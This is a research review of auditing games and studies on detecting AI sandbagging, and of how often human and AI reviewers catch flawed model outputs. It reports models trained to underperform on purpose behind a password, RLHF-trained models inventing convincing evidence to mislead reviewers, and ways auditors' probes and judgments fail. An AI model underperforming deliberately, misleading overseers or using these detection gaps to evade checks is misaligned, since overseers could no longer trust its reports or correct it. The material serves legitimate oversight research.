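A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign, and chose the tests. A blue team of about the same size had to state how confident it was that each model was sandbagging on each test. It did not know which models sandbagged or how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence.

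To guarantee that there was a right answer, the red team gave each sandbagger a password that unlocked its full ability. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by 10 percentage points or more on at least one test. A benign model could score at most 5 points below the model it was made from. The blue team never had the passwords. It could compare each model with a weaker one it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four models in the game, because the game was meant to resemble an evaluation of a single model.

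To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to every sandbagger and at most 50 percent to every benign model. Its evidence for each accusation also had to score at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The teams first played a trial game, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours and the red team made only a token effort to win. The final game used five new models and had two phases. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The blue team found out how it had done once the trial game was over, but in the final game it had to start phase two without knowing whether its first verdicts were right.

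### What the blue team concluded

In the trial game, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 91 percent for one sandbagger, 49 percent for the other, and no more than 30 percent for any benign model. It missed the second sandbagger but did not wrongly flag any benign models.

For the final game, the red team made its models much harder to detect. It also trained odd but harmless habits into some of them, such as switching languages while reasoning. The table shows the blue team's overall credence that each model was sandbagging:

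| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It flagged all three benign models and described Cedar, a sandbagger, as "the only model that should be deployed". Even with Oak, the team was more confident that the model was hiding its ability on a reasoning test (92 percent), where it was not, than on the hacking test (75 percent), where it was.

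In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test and checked how much their scores rose. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team changed its mind about that model. The team also cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, because training Oak on other tests had not improved its hacking score and the team had no time to train it on the hacking test itself. The team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

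Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19 percent of the time, and at most two right half the time. So the results don't show that the blue team did worse than guessing, but they also give no evidence that 240 hours of work helped it do better. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its credences to meet the winning conditions, so 95 percent may not have been its honest opinion.

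### Why the harmless models matter

Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model, altered only to look larger. The blue team had the original and knew it was safe, yet it gave the copy 95 percent. Among other things, the team noticed that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. It expected Yew to be more capable than the comparison model, so it suspected deceit when Yew behaved in ways that had looked like incompetence in the original.

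Baobab did better on a test of difficult science questions than the model the red team had made it from. But an AI tool that the blue team used to read transcripts flagged its score of 49.9 percent and suggested that it might be aiming for about half marks to avoid attention.

A red team member reading the same transcripts would not have had these suspicions. She knows that Yew is harmless, so a repeated command would not seem suspicious to her. She also knows that Cedar is hiding its abilities, so anything odd in its answers looks like a clue. If she predicts whether the blue team will catch Cedar, she may think about these clues and forget that Yew's transcripts contain equally striking oddities. In much the same way, the people who knew where to look in the blurred photographs may have missed the misleading shapes elsewhere.

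In the first phase, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers but also raised three false alarms on benign models, which shows that it was flagging almost every model. Without the benign models in the game, catching one out of two would have looked respectable.

In the trial game, the red team had not altered the benign models. A transcript-reading tool still flagged one of them 73 times, more than any other model, but the blue team attributed this to harmless quirks. False alarms became a serious problem only in the final game. The added habits probably contributed, but they can't fully explain the problem, because Yew had no added habits.

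In a commentary, Taylor, a member of the red team, and Bloom, the referee, compare the game with two earlier ones. A 2024 study called *Poser* included benign models, but its investigators were not blinded. A 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues had blinded teams looking for a model's hidden objective, but no benign models. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams in that game found the objective. They had to identify a specific objective, which takes more than general suspicion, but they could not lose by accusing a harmless model. Their success therefore doesn't mean that they were better investigators than the sandbagging game's blue team.

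### Looking again with the answers

After the game, the two teams worked together to find out whether the blue team could have won. Some of this work completed what the blue team had started. Training Oak on one correct answer to the hacking test raised its score by 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. This is fairly good evidence that the blue team could have caught Oak, because it had chosen the method before it knew which models were hiding their abilities and lacked only the time to finish. The same training would probably have cleared Yew.

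But the team would probably still have lost, because the training also raised the harmless model Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and one false accusation was enough to lose the game. Training on correct answers therefore works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer that only wants to know how capable a model is can train every model this way without knowing which ones were hiding something.

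Other methods were new, and the evidence for them is weaker. One of them, fuzzing, adds random noise to a model in the hope of disrupting the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. On tests where the models were sandbagging, their best score with noise averaged 1.09 times their normal score, compared with 1.04 times on tests where they were not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but scores usually rose in both cases, so a blue team that saw one model improve by 6 percent could not tell whether it was sandbagging.

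The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label. They looked mainly at the two sandbaggers and found some suspicious features related to errors and hedging. They also looked at the ordinary model that the red team had used to make both sandbaggers. Its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it had not refused anything. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a blue team might have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging.

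Knowing the answers also makes it easy to settle on a method that works by luck. Suppose a method gives each of the five models a score that has nothing to do with sandbagging. There are ten ways to choose two models out of five, so the two sandbaggers will get the two highest scores one time in ten. If researchers try ten such methods, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one picks out the right pair is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Afterwards, that method would look like the one the blue team should have used.

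None of the new methods separated the models that cleanly. Taylor and colleagues warn that when people already know which models are sandbagging, their success is not strong evidence that a blinded team would have won. The AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, describes sparse autoencoders as "useful for identifying sandbagging" but fragile, and does not mention that the researchers tried them only after the game.

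The blue team did have good evidence against Cedar during the first phase. It had used probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and Cedar's readings were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The probes look more trustworthy in hindsight than they did at the time, when they also gave false alarms on other models and the team couldn't be sure what they were detecting. After the game, the researchers entered Cedar's password and the readings fell, which suggests that the probes had detected something real. The blue team could not have made that check without the password.

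### When auditors know that one of two models is bad

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave their blue team an easier problem. The red team handed over models in pairs, and the blue team knew that one model in each pair had a hidden fault. It had to pick the bad model and work out what was wrong with it, with hints from the red team if needed. There were six rounds, the first two with image classifiers and the rest with language models:

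| Hidden fault | Picked the bad model? | Worked out the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads images that contain a small mark | In 82% of pairs, and in all of them with a hint | No |
| Is easily fooled by altered images | Yes | No |
| Secretly uses personal data about the user | Yes, without hints | Yes, without hints |
| Claims that incurable diseases have cures | Yes, without hints | No, even with hints |
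| Promotes a brand of detergent | Yes | Yes, with hints |
| Has lost its knowledge of the Harry Potter books | Yes, with a very strong hint | Yes, with a very strong hint |

The results for image classifiers come from the most successful method. Others did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

When auditors know that exactly one of two models is bad, any difference between them can help. In the round about false cures, the bad model had extra components left over from its training. The blue team could see them without questioning the model, and it identified the bad model with high confidence but never discovered what was wrong with it. The same clue would have helped little in the sandbagging game, where the red team had also retrained some of the benign models. A game with pairs also can't measure false alarms separately from misses, because an auditor who accuses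 the good model has also missed the bad one.

The hints came from people who already knew the answer. In the false-cures round, one hint was that the two models responded differently when asked for a story about a girl being treated for cancer. The blue team tried this and found that the bad model's patients almost always recovered, while the other model's were more likely to die. Those happy endings are an obvious clue to someone who knows the fault, but the blue team still did not work it out. Balappanawar and colleagues don't report how useful the red team expected the hint to be, but whoever wrote it had to judge how it would look to people who didn't know the fault, just as a red-teamer does with a planted flaw.

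The study also includes a success that depended on hindsight. In the first round, a tool that compares the internal activity of two models picked the bad one in 9 of 15 pairs, when guessing would get 7 or 8. Once the researchers used the images that triggered the fault, they could find internal features that responded to those images, but they recognised that they still couldn't find the features without them.

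### A game without a prediction

Neither game measures the overestimate, because neither study reports how often the red team expected the blue team to succeed. The sandbagging study gives only a small hint of what its red team expected. Taylor and Bloom were surprised by how badly one of the harmless habits disrupted the probes, although the red team had chosen it for that purpose. This suggests that even people who know the answers can underestimate false alarms, but it is one anecdote about a detection tool rather than about human judgment.

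The game was also too small to provide a blind detection rate. It covered ten models, counting the trial, and had only one blue team, which could not replay the same models once it knew the answers. All four sandbaggers came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right and wrong answers, unlike much real work.

The red team also trained the sandbagging into its models directly. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might have to reason about when to hide its ability, and that reasoning could expose it. It might also resist attempts to bring out its full ability, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If a sandbagger has only learned to give worse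 answers, asking it whether it is holding back may reveal nothing, even if the same question would work on a model that knew it was holding back.

The 2026 game in which auditors looked for sabotaged AI safety research avoids some of these problems. Shenoy and colleagues had 25 auditors carry out 104 audits and told them that each project had a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged. If a credence in sabotage of 50 percent or more counts as flagging a project, the auditors flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged projects they saw (55 percent) and 17 of the 49 honest ones (35 percent). At those rates, if only 1 project in 100 were sabotaged, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged projects would be sabotaged.

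The saboteur's lowest ratings of how easy the flaws would be to catch were informative, since no auditor identified any of the flaws in the two attacks rated hardest. But the ratings were scores from 0 to 4 rather than predicted detection rates, so they don't show how large the overestimate was either.

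## What people catch when they check AI answers blind

A red team trained the sandbagging models to hide their abilities, but overseers more often check ordinary AI answers, some of which are unintentionally wrong. Several studies have measured how often people catch these errors when they do not know which answers are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people caught a model's wrong answers before and after its training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. An answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right, so the training could make wrong answers harder to catch.

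Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to reading questions. They had three minutes to look at a passage of several thousand words, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Participants in both groups earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

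| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Approved after training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 52.1% |

The study's abstract gives the increases in the first and last rows as 24.1 and 18.3 percent, but these are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, people approved about 60 percent more of the wrong answers. The last column slightly overstates how often reviewers caught errors, because it counts undecided reviewers as having caught them.

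The training hardly improved the answers. On the reading questions in the first row, reviewers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the later answers, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Before the training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

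In programming, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks reviewers usually make. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, while those from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the reviewer caught the earlier program, which passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests, but was fooled by the later one, which passed only 26.8 percent. Someone who had seen the full results might well have expected the more broken program to be easier to catch.

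These models were small and far behind today's, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But they show that an estimate can go out of date. If a developer correctly believed that reviewers caught 59 percent of the first model's wrong answers and kept that estimate after the training, it would have been 24 points too high, even without the curse of knowledge.

### Checking a model that is usually right

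Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could catch the mistakes of a model they had good reason to trust. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People made a guess, questioned a chatbot (GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had tested the chatbot on the questions beforehand and chosen them so that it was right on three of each person's four.

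With the chatbot's help, people got 71 percent of the questions right. The chatbot alone got 75 percent, so they would have done better on average by copying its original answers. Each participant had one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38 percent) ended up with the right answer to it. But they also rejected, or couldn't decide about, roughly 18 percent of the answers it had got right. Catching mistakes added about 9 percentage points to their score, while doubting correct answers took away about 13.

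The 38 percent overstates how often people caught the chatbot's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved luck, such as a participant entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21 percent of the chatbot's original mistakes, people noticed a contradiction in its responses or used them to work out the answer.

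Half the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second wave could earn another $15 for each one they got right.

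Freelancers with the list got 73 percent right and those without it got 74 percent. Another ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent. Two of those ten scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had GPT-4's answers, although two others did little better than chance. Seeing the AI's answer first may hold back the best reviewers, but a group of ten is only weak evidence for that.

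People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. One participant explained that they had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Like automation bias, it lowers the blind detection rate.

Confirmation bias can combine with the curse of knowledge. A red-teamer who hears that reviewers will have 20 minutes and a search engine may picture them finding the page that exposes the error, because she knows what that page says and what to type to find it. The freelancers had to work out what to look for, and many took an unsuccessful search as a reason to believe the AI.

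### Reviewers who already know the answer

An earlier study was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which sounds like successful oversight.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, people did best when they asked the model nothing.

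This suggests a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A person and a model can score higher together this way than either does alone if they get different questions right. But the person would never catch the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't have answered herself, which is where we most need oversight to work.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Nobody measured what the participants knew beforehand, and a hard question could lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. The pattern was also missing from the study's reading questions, which were about stories that participants had no time to finish. People with the model still did better than the model alone on those questions, so prior knowledge can't be the only explanation.

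If the explanation is right, this problem differs from the curse of knowledge, in which a red-teamer who knows about a flaw misjudges how well reviewers who don't know about it will detect it. Here, the reviewers themselves know some of the answers. Their detection rate is real, but it is an overestimate when applied to questions they can't answer.

Suppose reviewers know the answers to half of the test questions and catch every error on those, but catch only one error in ten on the rest. Their blind detection rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the developer then gives them harder work, where they know only a tenth of the answers, the rate falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A safety case that still relies on the 55 percent figure overstates detection by 36 percentage points. Blind testing doesn't prevent this error, because the original test was blind too. The test questions also have to be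 as hard for the reviewers as the ones they will face in practice. This gets harder to arrange as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which a reviewer has knowledge the model lacks.

### Planted and naturally occurring errors

Red teams usually plant flaws so that they know the right answer, but their results may not apply to the errors models make on their own. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe of a model's internal activity that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs. On the wrong programs from their own RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

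A probe may respond to things that people can't see, so human results are more to the point. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled sets of both planted and natural errors and measured how well experts caught some of them:

| Material | Where the errors came from | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | The model's own mistakes | 44.4% | 8.1% |
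| Programs for coding competitions | Bugs that a model planted on request | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| Sentences about surgery | Mistakes in arguments for an assigned answer | 89.7% | 8.5% |
| Sentences about law | Mistakes in arguments for an assigned answer | 81.6% | 3.6% |

The difference between the first two rows may not mean that planted errors are much easier to catch, because the tasks differ in other ways. A programmer can prove that a program is wrong by finding an input that makes it fail, and the researchers asked for such an input, but clinicians have no equivalent test. The doctors who helped build the medical set also agreed with the official answers only 51 to 59 percent of the time, so some "missed" errors may be differences of medical opinion.

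The way the researchers chose the questions and bugs also affects the results. They chose most of the medical questions because GPT-4 had got them wrong, so the questions were probably hard for people too. They chose the bugs because GPT-4 had failed to spot them, yet the programmers caught nearly all of them. A red-teamer therefore can't assume that flaws an AI reviewer misses will also get past a human.

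The surgery and law rows complicate the comparison further. The models had to defend wrong answers as well as right ones, but nobody planted specific errors in their arguments. Experts caught most of the faulty sentences, though they would probably catch fewer in everyday work. The researchers counted only sentences on which earlier reviewers had agreed, which removed many of the debatable ones, and the surgery figure is the majority verdict of three clinicians, not one clinician's.

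*FindTheFlaws* suggests that detection depends heavily on whether reviewers can check the work directly, so a team that measures detection on planted bugs in code should be wary of applying the result to medical advice. The paper doesn't establish that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones.

Flagging an answer as wrong is also easier than finding what is wrong with it. In the medical set, the clinicians' explanations matched the known problem in 34 percent of the 125 flawed answers the researchers compared. The auditors who looked for sabotaged research had a similar difficulty. An overseer who rejects an answer for the wrong reason still stops it but may accept the next one with the same flaw.

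### Warnings, labels and extra work

The same error can be easier or harder to catch depending on what reviewers are told about the AI and how much work a correction takes. While building the medical set, the researchers began telling the clinicians that the model got only 20 percent of these questions right. The one clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69 percent of the time before this warning and 58 percent after it. The other clinicians' agreement stayed at 54 percent. The researchers introduced the warning partway through instead of assigning it at random, so practice or a change in the questions may explain the drop.

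Warnings also seem to make people more likely to think they have noticed errors. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of an AI system that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93 percent of those who had been told about AI errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. These figures don't show what share of the errors people caught, since someone who noticed one may have missed many others.

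A recent study with teachers shows that people may leave an error alone even when they have everything they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

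The harsh mark was 3 points away from the fair one. Teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one when they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.59 when they thought it came from an AI system. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

The study reports that the AI label widened the gap by 22 percent. That figure comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the plain difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14 percent. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, one would expect the two figures to be closer. The label probably had some effect (p < 0.01), but its size is uncertain.

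Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary for general readers, says teachers were less likely to correct the AI's marks. But the main measure was how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark, which doesn't separate teachers who changed nothing from those who changed too little. The summary adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Yet the teachers generally rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, which suggests that reviewers may defer to AI even when they say they distrust it.

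This test measures what people do about an error they can see. It wasn't blind in the usual sense, since the list gave the errors away and every mark was wrong. If success in the projection model means correcting the error rather than just recognising it, the teachers' results suggest that s, the success rate of people who know the flaw, can be well below 1. Predicting that reviewers would see an error is different from predicting that they would fix it, and a red-teamer may be too optimistic about both.

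Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to ordinary checking. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States to compare tables from company reports with the greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from them. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Each person checked ten figures and could accept or flag each one. Some participants also had to type in the correct figure when they flagged one, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy.

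Requiring people to type the correct figure led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. People's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so the task can't have produced them. But sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so making someone more sceptical might not make them a better reviewer.

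The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Starting with three mistakes made no meaningful difference, according to the version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

A red-teamer estimating how often reviewers will reject a flawed output probably doesn't consider the form they have to fill in to reject it. If she pictures a reviewer who is as suspicious as she is and can reject an output with one click, her estimate may be too high even if she judges correctly how visible the flaw is. A detection rate from a trial with a simple "reject" button may also be too high for a workplace where reviewers must explain every rejection in writing.

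### Detection rates without predictions

These studies measure how often people catch errors, or show what changes that rate, but none asked people who knew about an error to predict how many others would catch it. We know of no study that collects both blind detection rates and informed predictions for the same AI outputs, although one may exist. We therefore have no direct evidence that people who know about an error in an AI output overestimate how many others would catch it, or by how much.

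For a set of science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, experts prepared flawed solutions from AI-written drafts. The solutions were meant to fool non-experts, even those with time to search the internet. The experts revised most of the drafts and approved the rest, so they presumably expected the errors to be hard to spot. But the researchers did not test the solutions on non-experts, so we don't know whether the experts were right.

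The other near miss is the experiment with 106 freelancers. GPT-4 had answered 12 of the 48 questions wrongly. For each of those 12, experts thought at least one of the six AI-written research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Yet freelancers who received the research questions were no better at catching GPT-4's wrong answers than those who did not.

The curse of knowledge could explain this, since a hint looks more useful to someone who knows where it leads. But the experts also thought most of the suggestions wouldn't help, and following those may have wasted the freelancers' time. If the researchers had also asked the experts what percentage of freelancers would reject each wrong answer, they could have measured the overestimate directly.

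## AI judges that are given the answer

A red-teamer who distrusts her own estimate could ask a language model for one. She gives it the holiday program, explains that the check for negative numbers is missing, and asks how many reviewers in 100 would notice. The model didn't plant the bug, but it now has the same information as she does, so its estimate could be too high for the same reason as hers.

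### Bias in grading

Researchers have used the phrase "curse of knowledge" for several faults in language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, applied it to models that grade other models' answers. Developers often give these judges extra material, such as a reference answer, background information or a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ComplexEval, to test whether this material can mislead the judges.

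The larger part of the benchmark has 1,056 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from 12 kinds of task such as coding and translation. Six models scored the answers with and without the extra material. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, then rewrote the worse answers to resemble the reference or appeal to the rubric while keeping their meaning, and all six scored the pairs again.

A reference answer made all six judges more accurate on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points, but less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, for example, rose from 69.2 to 74.0 percent on the original pairs but fell from 59.7 to 58.1 percent on the rewritten ones. Most of its loss came from the rewriting, which lowered its accuracy by more than 9 points even without the reference. Rubrics had smaller effects, and some of the losses amount to one or two pairs in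 a thousand.

The effects were larger in the other part, which has 400 harder samples. In one test, the judges were given the official solution to an Olympiad mathematics problem and had to locate the mistake in a flawed solution. When the researchers made the flawed solution look more like the official one, GPT-4o-mini failed to locate 55 percent of the mistakes it had located before, compared with 8 percent when nothing had changed.

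These are mistakes in grading the answers. The judges were not asked what a reader without the reference would notice, so the study does not measure the overestimate. A judge could grade every answer correctly and still expect 90 reviewers in 100 to catch an error that only 40 catch. The reference answer usually helps a judge to grade, but it can mislead anyone who has to predict what other people will notice.

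### Predicting which questions people find hard

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to the red-teamer's problem. The researchers asked 21 models how difficult exam questions are for people. According to the paper, the models also received the correct answers. The printed prompts don't show them, but the stronger models could answer most of the questions anyway. Like the red-teamer, the models had to predict how people without the answer would do. The researchers could compare these predictions with real students' results, and more than 300 medical students had tried each medical question.

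The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the model put the questions in the same order of difficulty as the student data and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Exam | Questions | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

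Across the four exams, GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The two Llama 2 models were the worst at answering the questions, and their correlations were only 0.04 and 0.10. Greater ability seems to help up to a point and then stop helping. These results are more mixed than the headline of The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle*, which blames the models' ability.

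People might not do better. The paper cites evidence that experts' difficulty ratings also agree only weakly with test results. The saboteur who rated planted flaws in AI research transcripts reached 0.53, but on a different task.

The models' estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale, and Li and colleagues conclude that advanced models overestimate students, as the curse of knowledge would predict. But the scales were poorly defined. The medical prompt asked for a number between 0 and 1, while the real values went up to 1.3, and it didn't explain what share of students a value of 0.6 stood for. Some of the apparent optimism may come from this mismatch. The study also didn't compare estimates made with and without the answer, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from knowing it.

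One likely cause is that the models found most of the questions easy. For 70 percent of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A model that gets nearly everything right can't use its own mistakes to tell which questions people find hard.

The researchers tried to get around this by telling the models to act as weak, average or strong students, but the instruction typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When told to act as a weak medical student, GPT-5 fell from 94.6 to 93.9 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o rose from 95.2 to 96.0 percent. The instruction was only a sentence or two long, and examples of real students' mistakes might have worked better. Averaging each model's difficulty estimates across the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues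 attribute this to random errors cancelling out, not to the models successfully imitating students.

This study is more relevant to detectability than the one on grading, because predicting that a student will get a question wrong and predicting that a reviewer will miss a flaw both involve predicting other people's failures. The tasks still differ somewhat, since the reviewer has a finished answer in front of her that may look convincing.

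### Starting again without the answer

A developer can test the same model with and without a piece of information, such as a bug report, by opening a new conversation that leaves it out. The tests can be run in either order and as often as needed, whereas a person who has learned about a bug can't go back to not knowing. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) used this method to compare models' medical diagnoses. The models were right 73.5 percent of the time when they could see the completed case, and 33.1 percent when they had to gather the evidence themselves. Neither condition included the diagnosis, so the comparison is about how much evidence the models saw, not whether they knew the answer.

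Leaving information out works much better than telling a model to ignore it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who lacked some of the information in the prompt. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. Asked about the conversation, the character still mentions a mirror and correctly says it is hidden in a warehouse. To measure how often a model would guess the hidden fact, Zhang paired each scene with a second version that had a different one.

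Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters revealed the content of speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and of speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Yet most of the models could correctly state what the character had heard and understood. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand cut the leak by about 20 points, from a starting level of more than 80. When Zhang instead gave the models only what the character could observe, the leak fell from 61 points to zero.

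Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the main test, so newer or larger models may need less protection. But rewriting the prompt in a different format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from zero to 21 points. A red team that relies on an instruction to ignore the flaw would have to retest that instruction whenever the prompt changes.

A fresh context also changes the task. A model that doesn't know about the missing check can't estimate how many people would notice it, but it can review the program. The red-teamer can have it try, say, 100 separate times, and the share of attempts in which it finds the bug is the model's blind detection rate. That rate is what she wanted to know if the overseer will be the same model with the same prompt and tools, but it is only a proxy if the overseer will be a person.

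A fresh context does not make a model a good reviewer either. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. It found 27 percent of them in a fresh session, 28 percent in the session that had produced the work, and 23 percent on a second review in that session. On a measure that also penalises false alarms, the fresh session was reliably better than the second review but not the first. No reviewer was given a description of the errors, so the experiment tests the effect of removing the work's history from the context, not the effect of removing the answer.

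### What a fresh context leaves in place

In Zhang's scenes, the hidden fact was arbitrary and appeared only in the prompt, so deleting it left the model with no way to know it. When the hidden fact is a flaw in a program, the reviewer still has to see the program, and the model may have other ways of learning what is wrong with it.

An AI judge may have been trained on the item it is judging. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model with no documents to read gave a probability of about 97 percent that Amazon's capital spending had risen in the third quarter of 2020, which it had. A well-known security flaw could be just as familiar to a judge. Telling the model to forget only partly helps. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues asked nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. The models did better on events from before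 their training data ended than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of that advantage.

Harder questions about later events don't seem to explain the rest. On the same questions from late 2024, a model whose training data covered the period had an average error score of 0.136, and one whose data ended in September 2024 scored 0.204. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from after the cutoff, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

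Asking the model whether it recognises the item isn't a reliable check either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to play survey respondents who had never heard of a particular product or organisation. Two models were each asked 96 times whether they knew the item, and answered no every time. But in a separate experiment, five models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The invented names may just sound less appealing, although the researchers tried to match them. A newly written flaw in unpublished work is safer than one from a public collection, provided the model can't look it up. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), about 1.65 percent of the search results supplied to a forecasting model revealed later information.

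The prompt can also reveal that a flaw exists. "What is wrong with this program?" gives the model a specific warning that an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have, and some models will then find fault even with correct work. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one model called 47 percent of correct database queries defective and another 33 percent, while two others made no such errors. There were only 15 queries, so the differences between models could be chance. When the judges in the ComplexEval study checked one criterion at a time, they likewise reported one or two problems in dialogues that had none. Including flawless samples in the test as controls would reveal this habit.

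Even if the blinding works and nothing leaks, the model may find the flaw because it is better than people at that kind of work. Most developers never found the missing check in the vacation code, but a strong model might find it every time. Its result would then be a poor guide to what a human reviewer would catch.

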